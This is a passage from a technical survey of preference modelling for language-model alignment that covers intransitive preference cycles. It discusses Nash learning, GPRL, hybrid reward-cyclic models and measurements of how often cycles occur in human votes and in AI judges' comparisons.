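In the example with three vectors, a policy that always answers A would lose 70% of the time to one that always answers C. A policy that gives each response a third of the time doesn't have this weakness. Against an opponent that always answers A, it ties when it answers A, wins 30% of the time when it answers B and wins 70% of the time when it answers C, for an average of 50%. By symmetry, it also averages 50% against B and C. If the policy shifted to 40% A, 30% B and 30% C, an opponent that always answered C would win 52% of the time.

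The equilibrium changes gradually with the population. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people, each with a preference about only one pair in the cycle. If 29.3% of people prefer A to B, 35.3% prefer B to C and 35.3% prefer C to A, RLHF without a KL penalty always answers B. If the first type became slightly more common than the other two, RLHF would switch to always answering A. The Nash policy answers A and B 35.3% of the time each and C 29.3% of the time, and these shares approach one third as the groups become equal in size.

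Finding the equilibrium takes some care, because a policy that trains only against itself can go round in circles. Suppose it answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. C then wins 55% of the time against the policy and B only 45%, so training lowers the probability of B even though it is already below one third. The researchers' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains against a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. If m is that mixture, the update is

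new π(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y preferred to m)),

where η is the step size. They prove that the policy itself converges to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the number of steps.

In a text summarisation test, an AI judge preferred the best Nash-MD policy to an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. Giving the reference policy more weight in the mixture lowered this to as little as 28.4%. Munos and colleagues caution that the two methods used different preference models, so the test doesn't show which method is better.

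Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, Nash learning produces a mixture of responses only if no response beats every other by a majority. If one does, the Nash policy always gives that response, even when the others form a cycle. In Xing's example, it always answers A, which beats the other two responses, while the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. In the college-aid example, it never mentions the grant, because 80% of students prefer the response that leaves it out. Halpern and colleagues connect this rule to maximal lotteries, a voting method that picks at random only when no option beats every other by a majority. A developer who wants to give minorities a share of the responses would need one of the proportional methods instead.

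In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to image generators, which they train through self-play. Their final loss resembles DPO's, but its reference is a blend of the previous policy and the original reference policy. They report better results than earlier preference-based methods.

### Training on several comparisons at once

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses GPM's planes to make it harder for a policy to exploit a flaw in the reward. Its method, GPRL, builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

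For each prompt, GPRL samples eight responses. Within each plane, it averages each response's score against the other seven, then rescales the averages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then adds the results across planes, using GPM's weights for that prompt. Without the rescaling, a plane with large scores, such as one that mostly tracks length, could dominate training.

GPRL also monitors what share of the variation in scores comes from each plane. If these shares drift too far from their starting values, GPRL gives less weight to the planes whose shares have grown and tightens the KL penalty.

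The table compares GPRL with GRPO using a Bradley-Terry reward. Both start from Llama 3 8B Instruct and use reward models of the same size trained on the same data.

| Test | GRPO, scalar reward | GPRL |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Average response length in tokens | 1,893 | 1,600 |
| MT-Bench | 7.69 | 8.33 |
| WildBench | 35.4 | 38.0 |

GPRL's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 44.2% with one plane and 56.5% with three. One plane is enough to represent a cycle, as the three vectors show, although Umer and colleagues treat the one-plane version as equivalent to a scalar reward. The ability to represent cycles therefore can't by itself explain the gain. Some of the gain comes from the safeguards against exploitation. Rescaling all the planes together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about 4 points, and turning off the monitor lowered it by 3.7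 points after three passes through the data and 8.7 after five. The main experiments used one starting model and one preference dataset, with AI judges.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Any set of pairwise log odds is the sum of a transitive part, which comes from one score per response, and a cyclic part. The score is the response's average log odds against all the responses, counting 0 against itself. In Xing's example, the averages are 0.27 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.80 for C. Subtracting the gaps between these scores from the observed log odds leaves a cycle, with log odds of 0.66 in favour of each of A over B, B over C and C over A. The majorities still follow the ranking A, B, C. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) makes the general point that preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive, because the transitive part may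 be strong enough to outweigh it.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build this split into a reward model. Their hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) gives each response a scalar r as well as a GPM vector, and predicts log odds of

rᵢ − rⱼ + s(i, j).

The scalar lets HRC represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, which GPM cannot always do. Suppose a fourth response, D, beats A, B and C, whose vectors are 120 degrees apart. In one plane, D can beat only responses whose vectors lie less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from its own, and the three vectors never all fit into that half of the circle. More planes create more room, but Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle for which no vector can represent a response that beats all its members. In HRC, D can have a scalar of 2 while the others have 0. If the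 cyclic score is never below −1, D then beats each of them at least 73% of the time.

In a test with artificial data of this kind, HRC learned faster than GPM and reached higher accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the gains were small:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best GPM | Best HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The researchers emphasise that, with the larger model, HRC leads by 74.5% to 73.5% on questions with several equally good answers. The percentages suggest a set of about 100 questions, so the lead amounts to one question.

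The learned cyclic part also evidently contains some of the ordinary ranking. The theory requires its vectors to average to zero, but with Gemma 2B they averaged (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. A developer therefore can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

Huang and colleagues also trained policies by self-play, starting with more weight on the transitive part and gradually moving to equal weights. With the Gemma reward model, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 43.0% to 44.8%. With the Llama reward model, equal weights throughout scored higher on MT-Bench in the second round, 8.42 against 8.14.

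### How common cycles are

These models matter most if people's preferences often form cycles, as simulations can suggest they do. Liu and colleagues drew random shares for the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle. They also proved that with three or more people who rank responses at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. This holds even if some responses tend to rank higher than others.

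The theorem has little bearing on large populations, however. In its model, the chance that a random person prefers one response to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If the researchers asked more people about the same responses, the majorities would eventually form a single ranking unless some responses were equally popular, so the cycles come from asking only a few people. Also, a cycle somewhere among hundreds of responses may not include the best ones.

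Measurements of human votes suggest that the effect is small. In the Chatbot Arena votes where Xing found a small cyclic part, the best scalar fit lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, compared with the 1 bit carried by a fair coin flip. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) studied 1.8 million votes from the same website and found that the Bradley-Terry model fails mainly for closely related language models. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard.

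Both studies compared language models across many prompts, which could average out cycles among the responses to any one prompt. Finding such cycles would require several votes on each pair in a set of at least three responses. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so they can't contain a cycle, and a model trained on them can learn about cycles only indirectly.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested AI judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgments of three answers, 12.2% of Llama 4's and 15.3% of Gemini 2.5's. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of cases.

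### Noise or several rankings

Many developers treat cycles as mistakes. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, had GPT-4o compare ten responses to each problem. Its judgments contained at least one cycle for 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems. Programs and mathematical answers are right or wrong, so these cycles are almost certainly errors. Ten responses make 120 sets of three, so a few wrong judgments are enough to create a cycle. The researchers then removed the weakest comparisons until no cycles remained. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, this raised the average score of the selected responses on five benchmarks from 53.1 to 55.0. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) applies similar cleaning to preference data, correcting or giving less weight to labels in cycles that conflict with a trusted reward model.

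In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that noise does not fully explain cyclic preferences. They had seven language models repeatedly compare 50 items in each of four tasks, including judging jokes and deciding whom a runaway car should hit. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

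Their test relies on a property of models that give each item one score and the same kind of noise. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C should be at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. The language models' choices broke this rule more than noise could explain, even with the wording and order of the options fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, just as three groups with consistent rankings can explain the Condorcet paradox.

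Preferences can also fail the test without forming a majority cycle. In Xing's example, C loses to A 60% of the time and to B 88% of the time, so there is no cycle. A mean-and-variance model can nearly reproduce those figures by giving the responses different variances, so failing the test doesn't rule out every model that ranks responses by their means.

Several rankings also don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. When OLMo 3 7B judged which of two cities was larger, the best fit to its choices had the equivalent of 4.9 equally common rankings, more than the 2.6 for human choices in the runaway-car task. City populations have right answers, so at least some of those rankings must be consistent patterns of error.

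*Voting with the Graph* (2025) filters out cycles but acknowledges that this may discard valid preferences when people weigh several criteria. It suggests checking whether the same cycle recurs across repeated samples. A recurring cycle is unlikely to be a random error, but it could still come from a consistent one, as in the cities example.
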